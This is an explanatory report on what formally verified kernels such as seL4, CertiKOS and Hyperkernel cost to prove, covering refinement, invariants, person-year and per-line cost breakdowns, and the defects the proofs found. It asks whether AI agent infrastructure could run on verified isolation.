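# What verified operating system kernels cost to prove, change and maintain, and whether AI agent infrastructure could run on them by default

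## What a verified kernel is and where the work of proving it lies

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full hardware privilege and keeps programs apart, so a mistake in it can expose everything else on the machine. A verified kernel comes with a machine-checked mathematical proof that its code behaves as its specification requires. Testing can find mistakes but cannot show that none remain, whereas a proof can if its assumptions hold.

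Computer scientists have pursued proofs of this kind since the 1970s. In *seL4* (2009), Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues reported what was to their knowledge the first one for a complete general-purpose kernel, a small system of 8,700 lines of C also named seL4. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has since verified the component that separates its customers' virtual machines. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a proof, written with help from AI agents, of the teaching operating system xv6. Verified kernels have remained rare because the proofs take so much work; the one for seL4 took about 20 person-years. Whether AI agents, programs that run commands and code on a person's behalf, could run on verified isolation by default depends partly on whether the amount of work is falling.

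### Kernels, microkernels and hypervisors

A processor runs software in at least two modes. Ordinary programs run in user mode, where they cannot use some instructions and hardware registers. The kernel is the software that runs in privileged mode, where these are available. Only the kernel can configure the memory management unit (MMU), which translates the virtual addresses that programs use into physical addresses. The MMU looks up each virtual address in a page table, which the kernel maintains for each program. *Modal Abstractions for Virtualizing Memory Addresses* (Kuru and Gordon, 2023) describes how kernels use these tables to isolate programs that do not trust one another. Two programs can both use address 1000 and reach different memory, and a program cannot address memory that its own table omits.

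Separation therefore depends on the table entries being right. If a kernel bug writes one wrong entry, a program may be able to read or overwrite another program's data, or the kernel's own, and the MMU will not prevent it, because it applies whatever entries are in the table. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, conclude that nothing can protect a system from faults in its kernel and that any single bug there could do arbitrary damage.

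How much code carries this risk depends on the design. Linux and Windows have monolithic kernels, in which device drivers, the file system and even parts of the graphical interface run in privileged mode. Klein, in *Operating System Verification*, gives the example of a graphics driver on a network server that hardly needs one. The driver has access to all memory, so an attacker who exploits a fault in it can take over the machine. A microkernel keeps only the few functions that cannot safely run outside privileged mode, typically about 10,000 lines of C. Drivers and file systems run as ordinary programs, so the server's operator could stop and restart the faulty graphics driver. The microkernel's small size makes a full proof conceivable, but its remaining functions depend heavily on one another, which makes each of them harder to reason about.

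A hypervisor does a similar job one level down, running several virtual machines on one computer, each with its own operating system, and keeping them apart. Commercial hypervisors can be very large, so some designers move the critical part into an isolation component, a small piece with sole control over access to each virtual machine's memory and state. A microkernel can also serve as a hypervisor. *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, that tried seL4 in this role on an autonomous helicopter. A team of professional attackers had broken into earlier versions of the programme's vehicles. This time the team had full administrator rights in a Linux virtual machine on the aircraft's computer but could not affect the rest of the system. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that one failed attack does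 not prove the system secure.

### From specification to binary

A specification is a mathematical statement of what code must do. It can be a single rule, for example that a user has access to a resource only if the security policy pairs the two. It can also set conditions on each operation. AWS specifies its isolation component by giving every hypercall (a request that other software makes to the component) preconditions, which must be true before the call, and postconditions, which will be true after it.

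Code is functionally correct if it behaves as its specification requires on every input. Tests can execute every line of a program and still miss an input on which it fails. A later version of the 2009 paper, also titled *seL4*, gives the example of a C fragment that divides x by y if x is smaller than y, and otherwise divides y by x. Two tests, with x = 4, y = 2 and with x = 8, y = 16, execute every line, but the fragment divides by zero when x = 0 and y = −1.

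The seL4 team proved functional correctness by refinement, which means proving that a more abstract description of the kernel allows every behaviour of a more detailed one. They used a chain of descriptions, each closer to the machine than the one before.

The abstract specification defines what every system call does but not how. Its scheduler, the part that picks which program runs next, may choose any program that is ready to run, or an idle task. The executable specification settles such choices, for example by having the scheduler search a set of queues in order of priority. The kernel designers first wrote a prototype in Haskell, a functional programming language, and ran real programs on it in a hardware simulator while they were still changing the design. A tool then translated the prototype into the executable specification, a set of definitions for Isabelle/HOL, the team's proof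 assistant. The final theorem does not depend on the translation being correct, because the proof covers the generated definitions and the code below them, not the Haskell prototype.

The next level down is the C code, which programmers wrote by hand from the Haskell prototype. Haskell was unsuitable for the finished kernel because its runtime system is far bigger than seL4 and would need its own proof. The last description is the binary, the machine code that the processor executes.

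To connect two neighbouring descriptions, the team defined a relation R that pairs each state of the detailed one with states of the abstract one. It then showed, for every possible step, that

if R pairs σ with s, and the detailed description can move from s to s′, then the abstract description can move from σ to some σ′ that R pairs with s′.

A detailed system refines an abstract one if the abstract system could also have done whatever the detailed one does. The team proved that the executable specification refines the abstract specification and that the C code refines the executable specification. Refinement is transitive, so the C code also refines the abstract specification. The theorems use a deliberately crude model of user programs, in which a program may change any memory it can reach in any way, so the result covers malicious programs as well as careless ones.

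The 2009 proof stopped at the C code, so the compiler had to be trusted. A later, largely automatic step removed that need by comparing the compiled binary with the C code function by function. With the compiler at a modest optimisation setting, this worked for all the functions in the original proof except a few that operate the hardware directly.

As Klein notes, verification can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification describes the right program. The seL4 team partly addressed this by proving further properties of the abstract specification, including integrity (no program changes data without authority) and confidentiality (no program reads data without authority). Because the code refines the specification, these properties also hold for the code. Klein and colleagues estimate that working at the abstract level cut the effort for such proofs by at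 least a factor of ten.

### A small example: handing out a page

One example, simplified from seL4, is the operation a program uses to get a page, which is a fixed-size block of memory. In seL4, a program's authority comes from capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each identify an object and the holder's rights over it. To get a page, the program must hold a capability for a region of free memory.

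The specification has two cases. If the caller holds the capability, and the requested page lies wholly inside the region and overlaps nothing already allocated there, the call creates the page as a new object, gives the caller a capability for it, and changes nothing else. In any other case, the kernel returns an error and changes nothing.

The operation must also keep an invariant, a property that holds before and after every kernel operation. Here the invariant is that no two objects overlap in memory. If the new page overlapped a page table, the program could write its own table entries and give itself access to the whole machine. Other systems need other invariants. *Combining Type Checking and Formal Verification for Lightweight OS Correctness* (2025) states that Theseus, an experimental operating system without separate hardware address spaces, relies on each physical page appearing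 in only one page-table entry.

For this one operation, the proof has to show that, whatever arguments the caller passes, the code follows the specification in both cases, always finishes, and never accesses an invalid address. It also has to show that if the invariant held before the call, it still holds after. seL4's programmers made this easier by splitting most calls into two phases. The kernel first checks everything without changing anything, then makes the change in a phase that cannot fail, so it never has to undo a half-finished change.

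The rest of the proof is harder. Every other operation in the kernel must preserve the same invariant, even those unrelated to memory allocation, because a stray pointer write anywhere could break it. The kernel must also at some point take the page back and reuse it, which is safe only if nothing in the system still refers to it. Searching all memory for references would be slow, so seL4 uses a tree to record which capability came from which, and checks with a quick pointer comparison whether the memory region's capability has any descendants. Two invariants make that check sufficient. Any object still in use has a capability somewhere, and any capability for an object inside the region descends from the region's own capability. If that capability has no descendants, nothing in the region is in use. A third invariant deals with leftover references by ensuring that the kernel can start from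 any object and find the objects that refer to it. The comparison therefore depends on several facts about the whole kernel, and every operation must preserve each of them.

By 2014 the team had proved more than 150 invariants, many of them interrelated. Around 80% of the properties in the proof of the design are about preserving invariants, which people have to discover before they can prove them.

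### Who supplies the argument

The seL4 proofs above the binary level are written in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant. Proof assistants, which also include Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean, are programs that check proofs written by people or AI. Whoever writes the proof chooses the strategy and sets out the steps, and automation fills in routine ones. The assistant accepts a theorem only if every step passes through a small checking core, so a bug elsewhere in the software cannot make it accept a false theorem. When a step fails, the assistant shows the goal that remains unproved, and the proof writer has to work out whether the cause is a missing intermediate result, an invariant that is too weak, or a real bug in the kernel. AI agents can now do much of the writing, though in the xv6 project people still laid out the overall plan in detail and helped design the intermediate specifications.

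With a verifier based on satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), the developer annotates the code with preconditions, postconditions and hints, and the tool passes the resulting proof obligations to an automatic solver for that class of logical problem. Verus, a verifier for the Rust programming language, uses the annotations only during verification, so they do not slow the finished program. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) describes a short function from a verified kernel that takes the width of a physical address in bits and returns the largest address of that width. The precondition requires a width between 32 and 52, and the postcondition guarantees a result below 2^52. The developer adds a hint to treat the numbers as strings of bits, and Verus turns the code, specification and hint into one query for the Z3 solver. Any function that calls this one must then prove that the width it passes is in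 range.

Nobody writes out the intermediate proof steps, which saves a great deal of work. In *Atmosphere*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) verified an entire microkernel with Verus. But the solver can also fail to find an answer or run out of time, and then the developer has less information than the user of a proof assistant. Finding the annotation that would have helped often takes trial and error, and a query that succeeds today may fail after a small unrelated edit. Failure also doesn't mean that the code is wrong. When the seL4 team tried its binary comparison, which also relies on solvers, at a higher compiler optimisation setting, it succeeded for 214 of 266 functions. Most of the rest involved direct hardware operations that the method could not cover, and the team attributed 13 outright failures to shortcomings in its own tool.

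The two approaches overlap. Developers who use a solver still have to find the invariants, and those who use a proof assistant also use automatic provers for routine steps. The approaches differ more in what the user must trust. A theorem from an SMT-based verifier depends on the solver and on the code that translates the problem into the solver's language, both much larger than the core of a proof assistant.

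### Assumptions

Every such proof rests on assumptions about hardware and tools. The seL4 proofs assume, among other things, that the processor works as its formal model describes, that the handwritten assembly code, start-up code and cache flushing are correct, and that the proof tools are sound. The security theorems add conditions on how the system's builders have distributed access rights. The model also leaves out time, so the proofs do not rule out leaks through the timing of operations. Other projects make different assumptions, and some still assume that the compiler is correct.

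### Where the effort goes

Much of the work comes before anyone proves a theorem about the kernel itself. People have to build a formal model of the programming language and the processor, write proof automation, and prove general results that many later proofs reuse. They write the specification, often at several levels of detail, and correct it when they find mistakes in it during the proof. They then work out the invariants and write the refinement proofs.

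A finished proof covers one version of the code on one kind of processor. When the code, specification, hardware model or tools change, someone has to repair the proof, which is called re-proving. A port, which is a version for another processor architecture, needs new proof wherever the kernel interacts with the hardware. Upkeep is the continuing work of keeping the code, proof and tools compatible.

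Projects report this effort in person-years (py), the work of one person for one year, or in person-months (pm), of which twelve make a py. A total of 6 py could mean three people working for two years or six people working for one, so it doesn't show how long the project took or how much was spent on wages. Totals also differ in what they count. The 20 py for seL4 includes building tools and libraries but not designing and programming the kernel.

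## What the seL4 proof cost, item by item

In 2014, five years after finishing the functional correctness proof of seL4, Klein and colleagues published a breakdown of the effort behind it. By then they had also proved security properties, checked the compiled binary and formalised how developers set up a system on the kernel. Their table lists the effort for each piece of work, and the total is about 31 person-years.

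| Work | Effort | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel: Haskell prototype | 2 py | estimate |
| Kernel: C code | 0.2 py | estimate |
| Tools, proof libraries and formal frameworks | 9 py | estimate |
| Abstract and executable specifications | 0.5 py | estimate |
| Proof that the executable specification refines the abstract one | 8 py | estimate |
| Proof that the C code refines the executable specification | 3 py | estimate |
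| Proof of a faster route for common messages | 0.4 py | count |
| Integrity | 7.4 pm | count |
| Confidentiality | 40.7 pm | count |
| Comparison of the binary with the C code | 2 py | estimate |
| capDL, a language for describing who holds which capabilities | 2 py | count |

The kernel and its functional correctness proof took 22.7 person-years between April 2005 and July 2009, equivalent to a little over five people working full-time.

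For the entries marked as counts, the team worked out each contributor's effort week by week. Klein and colleagues call the other figures rough, conservative estimates. The estimates make up almost 25 of the 31 py, including all of the original correctness proof, so a figure such as 8 py is approximate. The binary entry is especially rough because two people at different institutions did that work over 20 months alongside other projects.

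The table leaves out the same paper's analysis of the longest time each system call can take and its proof about the program that sets up a system at start-up. All the work on seL4 up to 2014 therefore took somewhat more than 31 person-years.

### The kernel, the specifications and the tools

Most of the 2.2 person-years for the kernel went into the Haskell prototype, including its design, documentation and testing. Once they had settled the design in the prototype, the programmers wrote a first C version in three weeks, and the C code took about two months of work in all.

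The split between programming and proof effort depends partly on how a project records its work. The executable specification took only 3 person-months because the team only had to set up the translation from the prototype. A project that wrote the same specification directly in its proof assistant would have to record much of that work as proof effort. A later journal version of *seL4* groups the work differently and reports about 30 person-months (2.5 person-years) for the abstract specification, the prototype and the C code together.

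The team spent nine py on groundwork it needed before it could prove much about seL4 itself. This included a precise model of C. Kernel code sometimes breaks C's rules on purpose, for example by turning an integer into a pointer when it handles page tables, so the model treats memory as a function from addresses to bytes. On top of this model, the team built rules for reasoning about well-behaved code in terms of typed objects, which is much quicker than reasoning about bytes. The team also wrote a library of facts about fixed-size machine words, a parser that reads the kernel's C source into Isabelle/HOL, and a tool that generates C code for reading and writing data the kernel packs into a few bits, together with a specification and a proof of that code.

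In principle another project could reuse all this, but Klein (2010), in *Large-scale proof and libraries in Isabelle/HOL*, listed developing and maintaining libraries among the things that had turned out to be a problem. He said that some of the project's libraries were reusable, but that this took extra work, which was usually worth it. The 9 py are therefore not quite a one-off effort, even for a team that starts with the same tools.

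### Why the invariants took most of the effort

The two refinement proofs took 11 person-years in total. The design proof, which relates the executable specification to the abstract one, took 8. The C proof, which relates the C code to the executable specification, took a little under 3, even though C is a messier language than Haskell and the C code is longer than the Haskell prototype.

Klein and colleagues attribute 80% of the effort in the design proof to invariants. By their figures, stating and proving the invariants took about 6.4 person-years, while showing that the two specifications correspond took only about 1.6. Roughly 75 of the invariants belong to the abstract specification and 80 to the executable one. The team proved no invariants on the C code.

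Invariants vary considerably in difficulty. Some require that objects have the right type, for example that a capability meant to refer to a thread does. The prover could show automatically that most of the kernel preserves these, but it could not do this for the operations that delete objects or turn free memory into new ones. Many of the other invariants exist only to make those two cases provable. Another group concerns data structures, such as the requirement that every back link in a doubly linked list points to the right element. These are easy to state, but kernel code often breaks them for a few lines while it updates a list, and the proof has to show that it restores them.

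Most of the effort went into invariants about how seL4's own algorithms work. A simple one is that the idle thread, which runs when nothing else can, is always in the idle state and no other thread ever is. This lets the programmers leave out certain checks. The invariants that make it safe to reuse a page after one pointer comparison are much harder to prove, because they connect objects in distant parts of memory.

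The C proof avoided nearly all of this. The C code followed the prototype, so most C functions had a similarly structured counterpart in the executable specification, and the team could compare the two piece by piece. The proof framework also let the team reuse the invariants already proved about the specification. The remaining work mostly dealt with how C lays out data, though the team also had to prove a few extra invariants to justify optimisations.

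The split between 8 py for the design proof and 3 py for the C proof also reflects how much low-level detail the verifiers chose to put in the prototype. Gernot Heiser, a co-author of the 2009 and 2014 papers, wrote in his microkerneldude blog post *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) that they put as much of it there as possible because they preferred working on the design proof. A more abstract prototype would have made the design proof less work and the C proof disproportionately more work. The invariants would still have been needed, because they follow from what the kernel does.

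The design proof took almost three times as much work as the C proof, partly because it is twice as long, with 110,000 lines to the C proof's 55,000. *Productivity for proof engineering* (Staples, Jeffery and colleagues, 2014) examined nine projects connected with the seL4 verification and found a strong linear relationship between effort in person-weeks and lines of proof, both for projects and for individuals. The two refinement proofs fit that pattern only loosely, at about 14,000 lines per person-year for the design proof and 18,000 for the C proof.

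The UCLA Secure Unix project, which tried to verify a kernel in the 1970s, finished 90% of its specification and 20% of its implementation proofs in 5 person-years. It too concluded that reasoning about invariants dominated the work.

### The later proofs

After 2009 the team turned to the security properties. Integrity took only 7.4 person-months, because the team proved it on the abstract specification and refinement extended the result to the code.

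Confidentiality took 40.7 pm. A specification that lets the scheduler pick any ready thread also allows an implementation whose choice depends on a secret, and another program might then learn the secret by watching which thread runs. Refinement alone doesn't rule this out, so the team spent 18.5 pm making the abstract specification deterministic and updating the existing proofs to match, and 1.8 pm changing the scheduler. The confidentiality proofs themselves took the other 20.4 pm.

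Of the 2 py for capDL, 7.2 pm went to the specification and 17.2 pm to a proof connecting it to the abstract specification. Four or five people worked on the proof over about nine months, and one of them did more than half of the work. capDL lets a developer write down the starting distribution of capabilities, on which the security theorems depend, in a form the proofs can use.

Together with the binary comparison and the faster message route, these additions took about 8.5 person-years, more than a third of the effort spent on the original kernel and proof. The integrity proof is the clearest sign that the original work saved effort later, but the tenfold saving is the team's judgement, because nobody tried proving integrity directly about the C code.

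### Why the published totals differ

In 2015 someone on the seL4 mailing list pointed to an article claiming that developing software this way costs around 25 times as much as developing it with no verification, testing or quality assurance. Heiser replied that he had no idea where the factor came from. Toby Murray (2015), another co-author of the 2014 paper, offered a likely explanation. Around 2012 people often quoted a total of about 25 py for seL4, and he remembered reading that someone could write a small kernel such as MINIX in about 1 py. He told readers to use the 2014 figures instead.

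The 25 py figure is the project's own. Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* gives it as the effort for the whole project, including exploratory work and models that the team later dropped. About 12 py of that went to the kernel verification itself. His 2010 slides list 2 py for the Haskell design, two weeks for the first C version, two months for debugging and testing, 12 py for the kernel verification and 10 py for frameworks. These add up to a little over 24 py, though the slides give the total as 25. The 2014 paper gives slightly lower figures for the same work, totalling 22.7 py.

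| Figure | What it includes |
|---|---|
| 11 py | The design proof and the C proof |
| 12 py | Klein's earlier figure for the kernel verification without the tools |
| 20 py | The 11 py plus 9 py for tools and libraries (20.5 py with the specifications) |
| 22.7 py | The 20.5 py plus 2.2 py for designing and programming the kernel |
| 25 py | Klein's earlier total for the whole project, with exploratory work |
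| 30 pm | The abstract specification, the prototype and the C code |
| 31 py | Every entry in the 2014 table, including the later proofs |
| 7,500 lines of C | The part of the kernel that the correctness proof covers |
| 8,700 lines of C | The same, plus 1,200 lines of start-up code |
| 10,000 lines of code | A rounded figure; with 600 lines of assembly the kernel has 9,300 |
| 165,000 lines of proof | The design proof and the C proof |
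| 200,000 lines of proof | The same, plus frameworks, libraries and generated proofs |
| 480,000 lines | All proofs and specifications in 2014, including the later ones |

Other authors often describe seL4's proof as "20 py and 200,000 lines of proof". In *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), Heiser objected that the 200,000 lines include machine-generated proofs, that people wrote 165,000 lines by hand, and that only 11 person-years (py) went into verifying seL4 as opposed to building reusable libraries. His correction matters when comparing seL4 with a later project that started with good tools. For a team that has to build its own tools, 20 py is the better guide to the effort required.

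*Proof Statistics*, a web page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, describes the 200,000 lines of proof as manually written, but the 2009 paper *seL4* says that they include generated proofs. The paper gives a finer breakdown and is the safer source.

The larger line counts come from later years. *Proof engineering considered essential* (Klein, 2014) mentions about 400,000 lines for a group of related projects, and Trustworthy Systems gives around 500,000 for all seL4 proof files in 2015. Neither count should be paired with the 11 or 20 person-years, because much of the additional proof comes from the later projects.

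### Dollars per line

Klein and colleagues put the cost of the whole 22.7 person-years at $362 per line of code. They estimate that if they verified a similar new kernel with the same methods, the proof would take 6 person-years and the kernel 2, at a cost of $127 per line.

For comparison, Klein and colleagues use an industry rule of thumb that certification at EAL6 costs about $1,000 per line of code. EAL6 is the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of computer products. Their 2009 paper gave the figure as $10,000 per line, which would have meant $87 million for a kernel the size of seL4. In 2014 they corrected this, calling it an embarrassing typo, which brings the estimate for seL4 to $8.7 million.

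The dollar figures depend heavily on the assumed cost of a person-year. In his earlier paper, Klein put the project at 25 person-years and $700 per line, almost twice the later figure of $362, although the effort differs by only a tenth. Over the same 8,700 lines, $700 implies about $244,000 per person-year and $362 implies about $139,000. The estimates for repeating the project differ in the same way. Klein expected 10 or perhaps 8 person-years at about $230 per line, while the 2014 paper gives 8 person-years at $127.

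The 2014 paper's conversions from person-years to dollars don't quite agree. Klein and colleagues put the security proofs at $78 per line, but the 4.1 person-years those proofs took would cost only about $65 per line at the rate behind the $362 figure. Heiser later described the total as less than $400 per line "not counting one-off investments into tools and proof libraries", but the $362 includes the 9 person-years spent on tools. Without them, the cost at the same rate would be about $220 per line.

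### Whether the comparison with certification is fair

In his 2016 post, Heiser also cited a figure from Green Hills, which sells a high-assurance kernel. About ten years earlier, the company had put the full cost of that kernel, from design to certification, at about $1,000 per line. This is one vendor's estimate for one product, but it agrees with the rule of thumb.

The Green Hills estimate covers more kinds of work than the seL4 figure because it includes evaluation and certification. Klein conceded that his own comparison with the rule of thumb is "not entirely fair", partly for a similar reason and partly because the Common Criteria mostly concern security properties, not functional correctness. But he argued that functional correctness is at least as hard to prove as any particular security property, and that verification is the most expensive part of certification. The seL4 proof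 also gives stronger assurance in one respect, since even EAL7 does not require a formal proof linking the design to the code.

A comparison that favors the certified product counts all 31 person-years against seL4, including the security and binary proofs. That comes to about $500 per line at the 2014 rate, half the rule of thumb. At the rate in Klein's earlier paper it comes to about $870, and the fees and paperwork of an actual certification could raise that to $1,000. The seL4 proof therefore seems to have cost no more than conventional high-assurance development, and probably less. The figures don't support a precise ratio, and the eightfold advantage comes from comparing a forecast of $127 with an estimate of $1,000.

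### Whether verified code costs only twice as much

Klein and colleagues compare this with ordinary software using SLOCCount, a program that estimates development effort from the number of lines of code. It puts a conventionally built seL4 at 4 person-years, half the 8 person-years estimated for a repeat. They suggest that halving the verification effort again would make verified software competitive everywhere, at least for systems of this size.

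The ratio would change if SLOCCount's estimate were replaced by the 2.2 person-years the kernel actually took to write, or by the 6 person-years a team in Karlsruhe spent on Pistachio, an unverified microkernel of the same family. It would also change if it used what the seL4 team spent instead of what the team expected to spend next time.

| Cost of the verified kernel | Against 2.2 py (writing seL4) | Against 4 py (SLOCCount) | Against 6 py (Pistachio) |
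|---|---|---|---|
| 22.7 py, as spent | 10 times | 5.7 times | 3.8 times |
| 13.7 py, without the tools | 6.2 times | 3.4 times | 2.3 times |
| 8 py, expected for a repeat | 3.6 times | 2 times | 1.3 times |

The 2.2 py was actually spent, but it is too low as a baseline, because the verifiers found many defects in that kernel and a company selling it unverified would have had to pay for tests and repairs. SLOCCount's figure is only an estimate from a formula. Pistachio is a better match, because experienced people built it at a university a few years earlier. But they had already built another kernel, Hazelnut, and according to Heiser they experimented far less with the design. He also notes that Pistachio's figure leaves out later bug-hunting. By his comparison, Pistachio cost a third to a half as much as seL4, which agrees with the middle row of the table.

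The 8 py estimate is the weaker number because it assumes that the tools already exist and that the remaining proof work falls from 11 py to 6 py. Klein's version also assumes that the same team would do the work. A new team would have to learn both the kernel and the proof methods, which took a large part of the effort in the first project. The 8 py is therefore a lower bound for most organisations at the time, and Klein concluded that the approach did not suit casual software development.

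### What the effort found

Before the C proof began in earnest, student projects and the port of the kernel to Intel's x86 processors had turned up 16 defects in the C code. The C proof found another 144. The journal version of *seL4* instead reports that the proof found all 160, including 16 that testing, early use and static analysis had also caught. In both accounts, only the proof caught the other 144.

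The comparison is weaker evidence about testing than it seems, because the early users were trying out the kernel rather than testing it systematically. The executable specification is a better indication, since the team had tested it relatively well but still found a surprising number of simple typos in it during the design proof.

The 144 defects were mainly typing errors, misreadings of the specification, and code that a programmer had forgotten to update. None was a flaw in an algorithm. For example, the interrupt controller returned 0xFF to signal that no interrupt was active, but one line of the kernel checked for zero instead. Many of the defects could crash the kernel or open a security hole.

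The design proof exposed the deeper mistakes and led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. Roughly half of these changes corrected bugs, and the team made the rest to simplify the proof. Typical bugs were missing checks on input from user programs, or side effects that broke an invariant halfway through an operation. These 250 or so bugs and the 160 in the C code add up to about 410, whereas Klein's slides give 460. Both totals include mistakes in the specifications, so neither is a count of defects in running code.

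The later proofs found far fewer errors. Verifying the faster message route exposed a few mistakes in unusual cases, and fixing them slowed the route slightly. The confidentiality work revealed many channels that could leak information, some of which surprised even people who had worked on seL4 for years. Apart from the scheduler change and one minor simplification, the team left the C code alone and dealt with the channels by specifying how system builders must configure the kernel. The binary comparison found no compiler bugs, only small mismatches between the team's model of C and the compiler's that had not caused wrong behaviour.

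## What other verified kernels and hypervisors cost

Klein and colleagues estimated that the same team could repeat seL4 in 8 person-years. Nobody has tried, but other groups have verified kernels and hypervisors by different methods, and those that report their effort put it at 2 to 4 person-years. Better methods explain part of the difference, but some of these teams also verified much less code than the seL4 team, and some reused tools or designs from earlier projects.

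### CertiKOS and proof by layers

Researchers at Yale University developed CertiKOS, a framework for building verified kernels, in the proof assistant Coq (now Rocq). The largest kernel they built with it, mC2, has about 6,100 lines of C and 400 lines of x86 assembly, and can also act as a hypervisor. Gu, Shao and colleagues (2016) wrote in *CertiKOS* that, to their knowledge, mC2 was the first complete general-purpose kernel with fine-grained locking and a proof of functional correctness. Fine-grained locking lets several processor cores run kernel code at the same time, and a core waits only when it needs a data structure that another core is using.

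The seL4 proof covers a kernel that runs on one core. A multicore kernel is much harder to verify because one core can change shared memory while another is halfway through an operation, so the proof has to cover every order in which their instructions might interleave. Some researchers had believed that verifying such a kernel was impossible in practice, or at least took far more work than verifying a sequential one.

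Gu, Shao and colleagues (2019), in *Building Certified Concurrent OS Kernels*, kept verification manageable by arranging the kernel's modules in layers. Each layer offers operations to the layer above, and each operation has a specification. For every module, the team proved that its code, running on the operations of the layer below, meets its own layer's specification. Proofs about higher modules use only that specification, so nobody has to look at the lower code again.

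One of the kernel's locks works like a ticket machine in a shop. It keeps two numbers, the next free ticket and the ticket now being served. To get the lock, a core reads the next free ticket and adds one to it in a single indivisible instruction, then loops until its ticket is served. To release the lock, the core adds one to the number being served. The team proved that two cores never hold the lock at once, since no two cores have the same ticket, and that every waiting core eventually gets the lock. The second proof assumes that the hardware runs each core at least once every n steps and that any core holding the lock releases it within m steps. A waiting core then loops at most n × m × c times, where c is the number of cores.

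In the layer above, taking the lock is a single step. A kernel function might take the lock, change the shared data and release the lock, and in the next layer up that whole function is also a single step.

To prove the code on one core, the team represents all the other cores as a function. Each time the code is about to touch shared state, the function returns a list of what the other cores have done in the meantime. The proof must hold for every function that meets stated conditions, such as the rule about releasing locks in time. The team then proves that each core's code meets the conditions that the other cores' proofs assume. While a core works only on its private data, the other cores cannot affect it, so the team can reason about that code as if the machine had one core.

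The proof of the ticket lock exposed a bug that all the team's tests had missed. In the original code, a core waited while the number being served was less than its own ticket. Tickets are 32-bit numbers, so the ticket after 2^32 − 1 is 0. Because the number being served is never less than 0, a core with ticket 0 would enter at once, even if another core held the lock. The team also found and fixed a bug in a popular operating systems textbook's queue algorithm that could leave a waiting thread asleep forever.

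The theorem guarantees that any program running on mC2 can observe only what it could also observe if the specification ran in the kernel's place, and that every system call eventually returns. The team compiled the C code with a version of CompCert, a compiler with its own correctness proof, so the theorem also covers the assembly code. People who want to rely on the theorem have to trust the Coq checker and the assembler, and read the 450 lines that specify the system calls and the 943 lines that model the hardware.

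The proof does not cover the boot loader, the code that initialises the processors and devices, the program loader and some drivers, including the disk driver. It also assumes that memory behaves as if the cores' atomic instructions took effect one at a time in a single order, which is simpler than x86 processors' actual behaviour. Gu and colleagues expected the proof to hold under a more accurate model but had not formalised this.

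The published totals for CertiKOS range from 2 to 4 person-years, depending on what they include. The table below combines figures from Shao's talk *CertiKOS* (2018) with the breakdown of the mC2 work that Gu and colleagues published a year later.

| Work on CertiKOS | Effort |
|---|---|
| mCertiKOS, a sequential kernel of 3,000 lines | 1 py |
| Interrupts and device drivers | 0.5 py |
| Security proof | 0.5 py |
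| Framework for concurrent layers | 1 py |
| New features in mC2, with their proofs | 1 py |

These add up to 4 py. Gu and colleagues put the sequential kernel at 2 py, which fits Shao's figures if that total includes the interrupt and security work. The 2 py that Shao gives for mC2 therefore covers only extending an existing verified kernel and making it concurrent. On his closing slide, Shao puts CertiKOS as a whole at under 3 py, and *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives 3 py. Both figures may leave out the interrupt and security work, which would bring the total down to 3 py, but neither source explains how the figure was counted.

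The 4 person-years, or 3.5 without the security proof, is the closest counterpart to seL4's 20 person-years for proofs and tools, because mC2 contains the sequential kernel and depends on the framework. Much of the saving comes from the layers, which keep each proof local. When the team moved to several cores, it could reuse unchanged any layer that touched only private data. The proofs are still long. The concurrency features needed about 50,000 lines of proof scripts, on top of some 45,000 lines of specifications, definitions, lemmas and invariants.

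The comparison also favours CertiKOS in two ways. CompCert already existed, whereas the seL4 team had to build its own model of C. Shao also said in his talk that his team had been working on kernel development, formal proof and programming language theory for more than 15 years, and that these fields belong to separate communities and most people can do only one of them. The person-year figures don't include that experience, which a new group would have to acquire first.

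### Hyperkernel and the finite interface

Nelson, Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues (2017), in *Hyperkernel*, redesigned the system calls of xv6, a Unix-like teaching system, so that the Z3 solver could check them without step-by-step guidance. Their kernel has 7,419 lines of C and assembly, with 50 handlers for system calls, exceptions and interrupts. The 2026 proof written with AI agents was also of xv6.

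For each handler, the programmer writes a specification in Python. The verifier follows every path through the compiled code and asks Z3 to prove that

for all s, t and x, if s ~ t, then spec(s, x) ~ impl(t, x).

Here s is a state of the specification, t is a state of the kernel's memory and x is the call's arguments. The expression s ~ t means that the two states correspond and that the kernel's invariants hold in t, while spec(s, x) and impl(t, x) are the states after the call. This is refinement, as in the seL4 proof, but a program, Z3, does the proving by looking for values of s, t and x that make the statement false. If it shows that there are none, the handler is correct. If it finds some, the verifier usually turns them into a test case that triggers the bug.

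The verifier can follow every path only if each one ends, and Z3 can handle them only if they are short. The team therefore made the interface finite, so that every handler finishes within a small, fixed number of steps, however many files, pages or processes the system has.

The system call dup is an example. A Unix program refers to each of its open files by a small number, and dup gives it another number for the same file. The POSIX standard, which defines how Unix systems behave, requires the kernel to pick the lowest unused number. To find it, the kernel has to search a table, which takes longer as the table grows. In Hyperkernel the program proposes a number, and the kernel only checks whether it is free. Because all the handlers work this way, raising the maximum number of pages a hundredfold did not noticeably slow Z3.

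The finite interface also left the team with fewer invariants to find, and invariants had taken most of the effort in seL4's design proof. Hyperkernel keeps its records in arrays, which solvers handle well. It also maintains a linked list of free pages, but the team didn't have to prove the list correct. A program picks a page from the list, and the kernel then checks in an array whether the page is free. If the list were wrong, the request would fail, but isolation would still hold. The invariants on the kernel's data take up 197 lines of C. The general properties that every handler must preserve, such as that a process can write only to pages it owns, take up another 263 lines of Python.

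Some properties were still hard for the solver, Z3. The kernel counts how many descriptors (the numbers that programs use for open files) refer to each file, and the team wanted to prove that this count, c, is always right. Z3 could search endlessly if the property was stated in terms of the size of a set, so the team instead had Z3 check that the descriptors can be ordered so that the first c refer to the file and the rest don't. A library hides this restatement from the programmer.

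### What the finite interface costs its users

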